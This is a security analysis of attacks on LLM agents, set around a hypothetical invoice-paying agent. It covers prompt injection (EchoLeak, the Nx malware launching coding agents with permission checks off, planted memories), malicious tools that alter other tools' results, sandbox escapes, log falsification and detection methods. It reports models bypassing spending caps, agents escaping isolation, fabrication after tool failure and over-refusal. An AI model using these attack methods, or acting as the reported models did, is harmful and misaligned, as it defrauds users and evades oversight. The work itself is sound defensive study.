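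An attacker who controls the harness also controls everything the model reads from then on. A false invoice usually affects one supplier, but a program inside the harness can change the account number in every register lookup and every saved note. It can also show the finance staff the correct numbers while sending different ones to the bank.

The harness's own protections may fail at the same time. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) enforced file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. An attacker who took over that code could probably bypass the rules. Operating systems avoid this by running the enforcing code with higher privileges than the programs it restricts.

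A program on the host can also rewrite the logs stored there, including any record that a person approved a payment. Copies already sent to another machine would survive, but the attacker could falsify whatever the harness sent afterwards. Investigators should therefore treat the host's logs as doubtful from the earliest time the attacker could have gained access.

Malware can use an agent to carry out an attack without altering the agent or its model. In August 2025, for example, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects. During installation, the malicious code looked for coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI on the developer's machine. It started them with their permission checks turned off and instructed them to search for sensitive files, including cryptocurrency wallets. These instructions came through the channel that the user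 would normally use, so a filter that looked for hostile text in tool results would not have detected them.

Stolen data alone does not prove that an attacker ran code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac application in which a hostile document or website planted instructions in the application's memory. The application then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose address contained the text. An investigator who found no malware would still need to inspect the application's memory.

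### A sandbox with no credentials or network access

An attacker gains much less from running code if the program has access to little. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that the damage from a compromised agent depends on the authority its harness grants. For example, a malicious model on a machine with no network access cannot send data to its maker by itself, and an agent without write permission for protected data cannot delete it. The same reasoning applies to an attacker's program in a sandbox.

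Suppose the company opens each invoice attachment in a new sandbox that contains only that file, has no credentials or network access, and returns plain text. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the software that opens the attachment can run a program there, but the program cannot read other invoices, contact the bank or send anything out directly. It can return a false account number, but the attacker could have written that in the invoice anyway, so code execution adds almost nothing to the attacker's power over the payment.

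If the company instead reuses one sandbox for all 1,000 invoices, a program that arrived in one attachment could alter the text of later invoices from honest suppliers. The sandbox would still protect the bank credentials, but the agent would receive false data from sources that the attacker could not otherwise control.

Isolation can also fail when results leave the sandbox. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, discusses software outside the sandbox that reads a coding agent's output. If that software treats the output as trusted settings or commands, the attacker may be able to run code on the host. The invoice agent's harness should therefore accept only the text it expects.

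*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more broadly that a sandbox controls which information a program can reach but not what the program does with information it is allowed to have. Improper information flows played a part in all eleven real attacks that the paper classifies. The paper also cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. A company that relies on a sandbox having no network access should test the shared services connected to the sandbox as well as the direct route to the internet.

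### How false information and code execution lead to each other

An agent with a shell acts on what it believes about software, so a false fact can be enough to make it run an attacker's code. For example, a forged documentation page might name an attacker's package as the one needed to read a supplier's files. The agent may install the package as a sensible step in its task, and the package's code then runs on the host. The page doesn't need to contain any instruction to the agent. Choi and colleagues tested forged maintainer comments that worked in a similar way, by making a dangerous command appear to come from a trusted person.

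Code can in turn produce false information, even when it runs only inside one tool. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) studied malicious tools that interfere with other tools. The malicious tool's description claims that it prepares the target's input or checks the target's output, so the agent calls it just before or just after the target. The malicious tool therefore doesn't break into the target. In one example, a tool that offered to validate financial data raised every stock price by 10%, and the agent received the altered prices as checked data.

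The researchers built a system that automatically created malicious tools for 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, then tested whether agents would use them.

| Effect of the malicious tool | Real tools affected |
|---|---|
| The agent called it before or after the target tool | 50 of 66 (75%) |
| It also collected data connected with the target tool | 48 of 66 (72%) |
| It also altered the target tool's input or results | 45 of 66 (68%) |

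A tool counted as vulnerable in these figures if at least one of five attempts succeeded, so the success rate in repeated use could be much lower for some tools. For many, though, the attacker's tool was called in every attempt. The existing protections that the researchers tried did not stop the attacks. In one test, the malicious tool changed a request for Netflix's share price into a request for Nike's, an error that could lead a trading agent to place the wrong order.

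Reading the tool's code may not reveal the harmful logic, because the attacker can keep it on a remote server and return false results only for chosen requests. If the whole tool runs on that server, the attacker never gains access to the agent's host but can still do everything a tool operator can.

If a tool of this kind were described as validating bank details, the invoice agent might call it after every register lookup and pay into whatever account it returned. The logs would show that the agent had consulted the correct register, so an investigator would need to compare the account number from the register with the one in the payment.

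Removing the attacker's code may not remove the false information it left behind. For example, a malicious tool might write a false account number into the agent's memory before the company discovers the tool. If the company then deletes the tool and rebuilds the machine but restores the memory unchanged, the agent could go on paying the attacker.

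## Comparing the risk of false information with the risk of code execution

An attacker who controls the machine an agent runs on can usually do more damage than one who feeds the agent a false fact. But false facts are easier to deliver, so a company may face many of them for every successful break-in. Its risk depends on both how often attacks succeed and how much damage each success does. For the invoice agent, which risk is larger can depend on a single detail, such as whether the agent's machine holds a credential for the company's main bank account.

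### Six points of comparison

| | False tool result | False memory | Attacker's program on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The ability to write something the agent reads | The same, and the agent must save it | A software flaw, a malicious package, or text that reaches a shell or a settings file |
| Reach | The current task | Every later task that retrieves the memory | Everything the program's account can reach, often including tool results, memory and credentials |
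| Duration | One turn, or as long as the source stays wrong | Until someone corrects or deletes the note | Until the company removes the program and replaces stolen credentials |
| Visibility | Low, because the tool calls look normal | Low, and the original source may be gone | Files and network traffic may reveal it, but the attacker can falsify logs on the host |
| Reversibility | Depends on what the agent did | The company can delete the note but may not recover past payments | The company can rebuild the machine but cannot recall stolen data |
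| Dependence on the agent's permissions | Almost complete | Almost complete | Slight: the program's account and any sandbox set the limits |

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test in which the attacker only had to send the victim 0.02 euros, with instructions hidden in the transfer's description. When the victim asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a convincing phishing message. The attacker needed no malware and no access to the victim's device. The test comes from a company that sells security for AI agents, but the low cost is plausible, and an invoice costs even less to send. Code execution usually takes more work, unless the agent has a shell and similar text can make it run a command.

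False information is hard to detect because a legitimate payment can also depend on data from a tool. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines a signal that some defences use to detect attacks, an estimate of how much outside data influenced an action. In one example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and her account number comes either from the user or from a legitimate lookup. In all 24 matched cases, the signal looked more like an attack when the needed value came from a tool. On average, this harmless change moved the signal further than switching to an action the user had not authorised, such as paying somebody else.

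Payments are also hard to reverse. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records that can show what information each party to a purchase received. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), these records are useful in a dispute but do not help when an agent buys something its user never approved. Liability for mistakes is also unclear. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British think tank, asks who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent, and argues that regulation has yet to catch up. A company would be prudent to assume it will bear the loss itself.

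The last row of the table depends on permissions that the agent cannot change. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that nine of ten frontier models bypassed the user's policies to lift spending caps in a laboratory test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale. The invoice agent's 5,000-euro limit is therefore reliable only if the bank, or software outside the agent's control, enforces it.

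### What CVSS measures

A CVSS score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much the attacker can then affect confidentiality (reading data), integrity (changing data) and availability (stopping the system from working). A program with full control of a machine can do all three, so code execution often scores near the top. For example, OWASP gives 9.3 out of 10 to a malicious library that takes over an agent's host.

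CVSS is poorly suited to false information because it scores flaws in products. If a thief uses a stolen login to change an account number in the supplier register, the register and the agent that reads it both still work as designed. There is no product flaw to score, however much money the company loses. A hidden instruction can get a score only if somebody treats the model's response to it as a flaw in a particular product.

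### EchoLeak, a serious leak without code execution

EchoLeak was such a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how an outsider could have stolen confidential data by sending one email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow the instructions. It would then put confidential details in the address of an image. The employee's software would load the image automatically, sending the details to the attacker.

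The attacker never ran a program on the victim's machine. The attack required the employee to use Copilot, but not to click on anything. It got past a filter for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a rule about where images could come from. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the most suspicious thing the employee would have seen was a broken image.

Researchers at Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the public announcement followed on 11 June. The term "real-world" in the title of Reddy and Gujral's paper on EchoLeak refers to a real product rather than to actual victims. Matsuoka notes that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers.

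Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave EchoLeak CVSS 3.1 scores that differ by almost two points. Microsoft's ratings come from the record reproduced in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), and the NVD's from Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |
| Access | Over the network, with no login or user action | The same |
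| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High impact | High impact |
| Integrity | Low impact | No impact |
| Availability | No impact | No impact |

A changed scope means the damage spreads from the flawed component to something under separate control. Under the CVSS formula, this rating alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the low integrity impact brings it to 9.3. The scope could reasonably be rated either way, because CVSS has no clear way to describe software that misuses access it rightly holds. An outsider's email opened up internal files, which looks like crossing a boundary, but Copilot already had permission to read them.

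The US cybersecurity agency CISA instead sorts flaws into categories. Its 11 June entry listed EchoLeak's technical impact as partial. The later entry in GCVE (2025), dated 14 June, lists it as total, with no known exploitation.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a higher CVSS score than the 7.8 given to the GitHub Copilot flaw that let an attacker run commands on a developer's machine. CVSS therefore does not always rank code execution above an attack that only misleads the model.

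### How AIVSS adjusts the score for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which reached version 0.8 in March 2026, starts from a CVSS score and adds to it for features that make an agent more dangerous. An assessor rates ten features at 0, 0.5 or 1. They include the agent's autonomy, the power of its tools, its long-term memory and its ability to modify itself. The formula is

AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

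where B is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten ratings. T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak or no protection, 0.83 with partial protection and 0.67 with strong protection.

In one of OWASP's examples, an insider poisons a database that a public-relations agent uses for context. B is 5.8, F is 7.5 and T is 0.97, so the agent's features add (10 − 5.8) × (7.5 ÷ 10) × 0.97 ≈ 3.1 points, and the final score is 8.9. OWASP's other examples include the following.

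| Example | CVSS | AIVSS | Severity band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions make an agent with coding tools infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.9 | Critical |
| A malicious library takes over the agent's host | 9.3 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Malware on a laptop feeds false data to a water-treatment agent | 6.9 | 9.2 | Critical |
| An insider poisons an agent's database | 5.8 | 8.9 | High |
| An attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 7.1 | High |

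False information scores much closer to code execution under AIVSS than under CVSS, mainly because of the formula. Flaws with high CVSS scores have little room to rise, so a large F narrows the gap. With F at 7.5 and T at 0.97, a 3.5-point gap between two CVSS scores shrinks to less than one point. The narrowing reflects OWASP's judgement that agents amplify weak flaws, not a measurement of harm.

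Some of the ratings are also debatable. OWASP gives the poisoned database the full point for self-modification because the agent retrieves content from it. But under OWASP's own rubric, the full point is only for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code. A self-modification rating of 0 would lower the score from 8.9 to 8.4.

Another weakness of the scoring is that strong protection cuts every score by the same third, which would take the malicious library from 9.7 to 6.5. But a sandbox with no credentials or network access could remove almost all the harm from an attacker's program and do nothing about a false account number. A company therefore has to assess each protection against each attack separately.

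OWASP warns against averaging the scores or giving much weight to decimal differences. It recommends treating scores in the same band as equal, so the false water-treatment data ranks equally with the takeover of a host. EchoLeak is not in the table because AIVSS requires a CVSS 4.0 score, and both of EchoLeak's published scores use version 3.1.

AIVSS may be most useful for its advice on repairs. When most of a score comes from the agent's features, OWASP recommends reducing the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the original flaw would do little.

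### Expected losses for the invoice agent

The company can roughly estimate how much money it is likely to lose each month by multiplying the number of attempts that month by the chance that each succeeds and the cost of a success. A severity score does not measure this loss. Every figure in this example is hypothetical and only illustrates the method.

| Attack | Assumed frequency and chance of success | Assumed cost of a success | Expected monthly loss |
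|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoices | 2 a month, each with a 30% chance | 4,000 euros | 2,400 euros |
| False bank account stored in memory | 1 attempt a month, with a 10% chance | 20 payments of 4,000 euros before discovery | 8,000 euros |
| Code execution, nothing valuable within reach | 1% chance a month | 2,000 euros for the clean-up | 20 euros |
| Code execution, with a credential for a large account | 1% chance a month | 500,000 euros | 5,000 euros |

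On these figures, the false memory is the most expensive attack. Code execution comes second if the credential is within reach and last otherwise. Without the credential, even a break-in every month would cost only 2,000 euros, less than the forged invoices.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the credential within reach.

| Changed assumption | New expected loss | Order, from largest loss to smallest |
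|---|---|---|
| None | – | Memory, code execution, forged invoices |
| Staff discover the false account after 5 payments | Memory: 2,000 euros | Code execution, forged invoices, memory |
| The chance of code execution is 2% | Code execution: 10,000 euros | Code execution, memory, forged invoices |
| The account holds 50,000 euros | Code execution: 500 euros | Memory, forged invoices, code execution |
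| The agent pays 80% of forged invoices | Forged invoices: 6,400 euros | Memory, forged invoices, code execution |

Code execution has a higher expected loss than the false memory if the monthly chance of a break-in exceeds 1.6%, or if staff discover the false account within 12 payments. The company can test how often the agent pays forged invoices and find out how quickly suppliers complain about missing payments, but the chance of a break-in is much harder to estimate. A range from 0.1% to 5% a month gives expected losses from 500 to 25,000 euros, so code execution could rank first or last depending on this figure alone.

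The 2,000-euro clean-up figure also applies only if the attacker's program cannot interfere with payments, as in a sandbox that handles one attachment and has no credentials. A program inside the harness could redirect the agent's payments without stealing anything else. If it redirected 50 payments of 4,000 euros each, the loss would be 200,000 euros. With a 1% chance of this each month, the expected loss would be 2,000 euros a month.

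Average losses also don't show how large a single loss could be. A forged invoice costs 4,000 euros, a successful false memory 80,000 and a stolen credential 500,000. If each month is independent, the company has about a 72% chance of at least one successful false memory in a year and an 11% chance of at least one break-in. A company that could survive losing 80,000 euros but not 500,000 might reasonably protect the credential first, even though the expected loss from its theft is lower.

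### What observers have found in use

Evidence from the web shows that people are trying to influence agents, but it does not yet show how much money they have made. In April 2026, Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google reported searching for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. They looked for phrases typical of injected instructions, used a language model to classify the results, and checked the remaining cases by hand.

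Many of the instructions were pranks or were meant to promote a business or keep AI agents away from a site. A small number were meant to steal data, and others were meant to delete the files of anyone whose agent read the page. The malicious examples were mostly crude, and the researchers did not see significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many there were, so the rise could be from a very small base.

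The search also missed most social media and did not cover private email, which is how invoices usually arrive. More importantly, it looked for instructions, so it would not have matched a page that only gave the wrong bank account for a supplier. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about how common false facts are.

Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies intended to influence the assistants' memories. Many of the links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Free software makes such buttons easy to add to a website.

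All 31 were legitimate businesses seeking recommendations, not stolen money. Microsoft did not measure how many assistants stored the prompts or how many users followed a biased recommendation. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft's examples of serious harm, such as a business that fails after biased investment advice, are hypothetical. Even so, the report shows that ordinary companies will try to plant memories when doing so takes little effort and might bring them customers. A supplier could try the same with the invoice agent.

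Some attackers want money. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also describes injected instructions on live websites. These reports are good evidence of attempts, but not of losses.

Confirmed losses are much harder to find. Neither Google nor Microsoft identifies anyone who lost money. RUSI cites a 370% increase in British reports of AI-enabled fraud, but these can include cases where criminals used AI to deceive people, so the increase doesn't measure how often criminals deceive agents. Evidence of real attackers is firmer for code execution, such as the malicious Nx packages of August 2025, but it still doesn't give a monthly probability or an average cost for a company with an invoice agent.

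A lack of reports does not prove that losses are rare. A supplier's complaint about an unpaid invoice may look like an ordinary payment error, and some leaks leave no trace in the victim's own records. Matsuoka describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that could send data from a user's Gmail inbox to an attacker. The agent's servers sent the data, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might have recorded nothing. The flaw was fixed in early August 2025, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

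### Why flaw counts and laboratory rates are not comparable

The more than 100 registered flaws in OpenClaw can't be compared directly with, say, a 60% success rate for false memories in a laboratory. The first figure counts defects in a product, and the second is the share of attempts that succeeded under chosen conditions. Neither measures the chance that a particular company will suffer a loss.

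A count of flaws depends partly on how many people are looking for them. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* says the number of security advisories appears to follow a product's adoption and community activity, not only its autonomy. A popular agent could therefore have more registered flaws than an obscure one and still be safer. Some flaws are never registered, others affect only versions a given company does not use, and a single flaw may give attackers thousands of opportunities before users install the fix. These counts also rarely include false facts.

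Laboratory experiments measure how often an attack succeeds once somebody attempts it, and often only once the false information has reached the agent. Public red-teaming competitions, in which people deliberately try to break agents, have the same limitation. Losses also depend on how often an attack is attempted, so one that succeeds 1% of the time can be more expensive than one that succeeds 60% of the time if criminals send thousands of invoices to carry out the first and nobody attempts the second.

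The company needs more information before it can use either figure or compare the two in euros. For a software flaw, it needs to know whether its own system is exposed, how likely an attacker is to try to exploit the flaw, and what the attacker's program could reach. For a laboratory rate, it needs the number of real attempts, the share that reaches the agent, and the cost of each success.

### Which compromise is worse

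There is a strong case that code execution is the worse compromise. An attacker who controls the harness can do almost everything they could do with false information, and can also bypass the harness's limits and falsify its logs. False information gives an attacker control of the host only if the agent can run code or change its settings. Recovering from code execution can also take more work. A company can correct one payment record after a false invoice, but after a takeover of the harness it may have to rebuild the machine, replace every credential and check months of payments.

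The opposing argument is that attackers can cause harm without running code. A thief who wants the invoice agent to pay the wrong account may need only an email, and the company may have no flaw to patch. EchoLeak could also have exposed confidential files through an email, without any attacker code. A sandbox can contain an attacker's program but doesn't help the agent detect a false supplier account number.

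A single case of code execution in the harness is worse than a single case of false information, but it is not necessarily the larger risk for every company, because it may be rare enough to cost less on average. The case for treating code execution as more severe is also weaker when the code runs in an isolated tool, where it may have less power over payments than a false entry in the supplier register.

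If a program on the agent's machine could reach the company's main account, the company should remove that access first. This reduces the largest possible loss and doesn't require estimating the chance of a break-in. False information will then probably be the larger remaining risk, and software updates will do little to reduce it.

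## Detecting false tool results

General instructions to be sceptical only modestly reduce the number of false tool results a model accepts. The harness can also check results with ordinary software, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The table lists five kinds of check, roughly from weakest to strongest, with examples for the invoice agent.

| Check | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
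|---|---|---|
| Format and range | An error page in place of a supplier's record | A thief's real account number |
| Authentication of the sender | A register entry altered on its way to the agent | An entry altered in the register itself |
| Patterns learned from past results | An invoice with an unusual tax rate | A forged invoice that follows the usual pattern |
| A second independent source | An account number that differs from the one in the supplier's contract | The same false number in both places |
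| Invariant check | A count of one supplier's unpaid invoices that includes other suppliers' | False counts that are consistent with one another |

The order reflects how much a failed check proves. A broken invariant proves that something is wrong with the tool's answers, whereas an unusual result may be genuine. The order of the last two checks can reverse against a deliberate attacker, because someone who controls a tool can make its answers agree with each other but may be unable to change a separate source.

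### Format, range and sender

A format check compares a result with the tool's published description, which lists the fields the result should contain and the type of each. A range check rejects impossible values, such as a negative price. Both work best when a tool has broken down and its output no longer looks like an answer. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a real incident in which an agent system mistook a stored error page for content and wrote a confident, invented analysis of it. In the paper's tests, an early check based only on published formats caught 55% of faults but also flagged 18% of correct results.

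These checks do little against theft, because a thief supplies a real, well-formed account number and can keep a forged invoice within the normal range.

Authentication can show whether a result changed on its way to the agent. In POTEMKIN, Zhan and colleagues used a proxy that altered results between the tool and the agent. If the tool signs each result and the harness verifies the signature, such a proxy cannot change the result unnoticed. The signature should also cover the request and the time, or an attacker could replay a genuine but outdated register entry.

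A signature does not help if the source is false. The same is true of a signed receipt, which records a tool call and its result. Zhan and colleagues' threat model includes attackers who manipulate search rankings or add false text to a knowledge base, and a search tool would sign those results like any others. They consider such attacks most feasible where agents choose outside tools by their descriptions or search material that users contribute. The risk is moderate for web search and lower for sandboxed agents limited to fixed interfaces.

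### Patterns learned from past results

Outcome Monitors, which Panthi and Abdelfattah released in August 2026, learn rules from a tool's past correct results. The monitors look for fields that are always present, numbers that are always positive, values that come from a short list, and dates that always fall in the same order. They also look for pairs of numbers with a fixed linear relationship. For example, if tax has been 20% of the net amount in every past invoice, a monitor can flag an invoice with a different rate. A monitor adopts a linear rule only when it has at least four samples, they include at least three distinct values, and all of them fit the rule.

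The monitors flagged 79.6% of silent faults in difficult tasks from ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step work with faulty tools, and wrongly flagged only 1.39% of correct results. They detected only about 46% of faults that were modelled on real incidents and written by someone who had not seen the types of rule. The monitors caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text.

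When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves it visible and adds a notice that names the rule and lists other tools the agent could use. Across four models, this raised the share of completed ToolMaze tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate experiment, a notice without the list of tools did no better than no notice, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. The agents therefore benefited mainly from learning about an alternative, which an invoice agent with only one source of bank details would not have.

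Completing a task does not show that the agent avoided the false data. In the tests based on real incidents, false values spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs the researchers could trace. About two thirds of those runs still counted as successes.

Panthi and Abdelfattah exclude malicious tools from their study. An attacker who knows what a supplier's invoices usually look like can forge one that follows the rules a monitor has learned. A learned rule might still catch a changed account number because it differs from last month's. But a genuine change of bank would also break that rule, so the monitor could only refer the case to a person.

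Detectors trained on a model's internal activity also need testing under attack. Yang and colleagues' classifier distinguished true from false arithmetic results almost perfectly in tests under ordinary conditions. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained similar classifiers on normal runs to predict when an agent would make a wrong tool call. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier for Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.695 in normal runs. It scored about the same under two kinds of attack but fell to 0.431 under a third. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next words scored 0.758 under that third attack.

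### Detectors for injected instructions

Many agents already have a detector that reads each tool result and blocks it if it appears to contain an injected instruction. These detectors also learn from examples, but none of the examples are false facts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 of them on outputs from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with injected instructions. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless text.

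| Detector | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

The detectors worked best on text in the same form as their training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, and Horizon-Labs trained its detector on inputs like those an agent receives. A company should therefore test a detector on output from its own tools before relying on a published score. Liu used fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would probably succeed more often.

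False alarms can also disrupt an agent's work. At its default setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, including a plain confirmation that a password had changed, and would have stopped 59.8% of tasks. Even at a 1% rate, the invoice agent would receive about 30 false alarms a month if it read three tool results for each of 1,000 monthly invoices.

Liu tested only attacks that were instructions, so the results provide no evidence about false facts, which even a perfect injection detector would let through. Outcome Monitors could flag an unusual value, but they might miss an instruction in otherwise normal text.

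Sometimes no single message looks suspicious. *Trust No Tool* (2026) tests agents with pairs of tools that look the same from the outside, one harmless and one malicious. Its defence checks the details of the agent's final action together with the earlier steps. This can expose a dangerous combination of steps, but paying a genuine invoice into a false account may look normal at every step.

### Second sources and majority votes

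A second source can expose a false value that looks normal. The company could compare the account number in the register with the one in the supplier's signed contract. If they differ, at least one is wrong or out of date, though the comparison does not show which.

With three sources, a majority vote can identify the right answer if only one source is false. More generally, if f of n sources are false and all give the same wrong answer, the n − f correct sources form a majority only if n − f > f. The company therefore needs at least 2f + 1 sources, so it would need five to withstand two false ones.

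A company needs fewer sources if its agent pays only when all of them agree. If at most f sources can be false, f + 1 are enough, because at least one must be honest and will not match a false number. But a single false or outdated source can then block a genuine payment.

Both formulas assume that the company knows how many sources could be false. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that this assumption can fail in a group of agents, where the number under an attacker's influence may grow as one agent infects another.

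The sources must also be independent. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) notes that agents working from the same wrong evidence may all repeat its error, so a large majority can reflect a single mistake. Asking five agents to read the same register entry gives no protection if that entry is false. The register and the agent's memory are not independent either if the account number in both came from the same email.

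### Silent faults in ordinary tools

An invariant check tests a property that every correct tool result must have. Researchers have mostly studied these checks on silent faults, in which a tool reports success and returns a plausible result that doesn't answer the request. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes one common type, the silent drop, in which a service discards a filter and returns more records than the agent requested.

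In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases across 15 tools from ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. Of these, 52 arose in the tools' APIs, which receive requests from other software, and 25 in the code that connects the APIs to the agent. For example, one database's website shows how likely a molecule is to kill microbes, but its API omits this information.

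A language model first searched the documentation for likely problems, and the researchers then tested those, so the audit does not show that 46% of tool calls fail. The researchers noticed that the agent generally reported obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often didn't mention that a result might be incomplete.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but mistaken requests to 15 public research APIs, and 11 failed silently in at least one way. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered search. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 records, about 691 times the correct count of 4,225. Six of the 14 APIs that the researchers could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested and reported no error. Three APIs ignored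 a filter when its value contained a typo.

### How the count identity works

In November 2026, Dip and colleagues presented SilentGuard, a set of invariant checks that the harness runs on tool results. Its main check applies to counts. Suppose an agent asks how many records meet a list of conditions. Let C be one of the conditions and G the rest. Every record that meets G either meets C or doesn't, so

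N(G and C) + N(G and not C) = N(G)

where N is the count that the tool returns.

For example, suppose 120 of a catalogue's 400 records meet condition A, and 30 of those also meet condition B. A correct tool reports 30 records that meet both conditions and 90 that meet A but not B, which add up to the 120 that meet A. A tool that ignores B reports 120 for both of these queries. Since 120 + 120 does not equal 120, the harness can detect the error without knowing the true count.

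The identity also catches other faults. If the tool combines the conditions with "or" instead of "and", the first two counts add up to 520. If it adds one to every count, they add up to 31 + 91 = 122, but the tool reports 121 for A alone. The identity misses a tool that returns anything beginning with "batch 1" when the search is for "batch 1" only. That tool wrongly includes batch 10 in one query and wrongly excludes it from the opposite query, so the sum is still correct.

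SilentGuard tests each condition in turn, with two extra queries per condition. If a count fails, the harness sends the original request again. If the count fails again, the harness removes it from the result before the model reads it. The harness then accepts only a count that has passed the check. After rejecting two other answers, it reports that it cannot determine the count.

SilentGuard also checks that every record in a list meets the requested conditions and that each request uses only parameters in the API's published documentation. Where no exact check exists, it uses learned rules like those of Outcome Monitors. These rules can flag a correct result, so SilentGuard only warns the model when a result violates one.

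### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues tested SilentGuard on questions about a catalogue of 400 synthetic records. The catalogue returned only counts, so agents could not inspect the records. The researchers introduced six kinds of silent fault, each of which persisted through every query. The table gives the average share of wrong answers from seven open models.

| What the harness did | Wrong answers under silent faults |
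|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Urged caution and allowed the answer "cannot be determined" | 73.3% |
| Asked a second model to judge each result, and blocked doubtful ones | 70.8% |
| Gave that second model the results of the count check as well | 6.1% |
| Warned the agent that a count had failed the check | 70.1% |
| Gave the warning and allowed the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% |

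The agents needed evidence from extra queries because a wrong count looks like any other number. A second model was almost useless as a judge until it received the results of those queries. Outcome Monitors had the same problem, as their learned rules flagged only 3.5% of the faulty runs in this test, and agents using them gave wrong answers 72.2% of the time.

The agents usually gave a number even when they had evidence against the tool result. After a warning, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. When allowed to answer "cannot be determined", some models did so instead of giving a number they doubted. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly found that telling a model to check the result is not enough, and that the prompt needs to name a failure state the model can report.

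Enforcement mattered because some models used that permission much more than others. With both a warning and permission, error rates ranged from 0% to 59% across models. With SilentGuard, no model exceeded 4%. Hiding the failed count also mattered. When the harness accepted only verified counts but left the failed one visible, the average error rate was 8.8%. Many of those errors occurred because agents kept changing the query until a version passed the check, then reported that version's count.

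More capable models had the same weakness. Three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in 70.2% of runs with faults, and SilentGuard reduced this to 0.5%. When the researchers told the models to run the count check themselves, 4.5% of answers were wrong. But on tasks without faults, the share of correct answers fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models refused to answer. With SilentGuard running the check, they answered 98.1% of those tasks correctly.

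### What SilentGuard gives up

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by withholding answers. With faults present, the open models gave no count in 95.8% of runs, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. One type of fault, in which the tool ignored the word "not", probably accounts for many of the lost correct answers. It broke the harness's extra query but usually left the original count correct.

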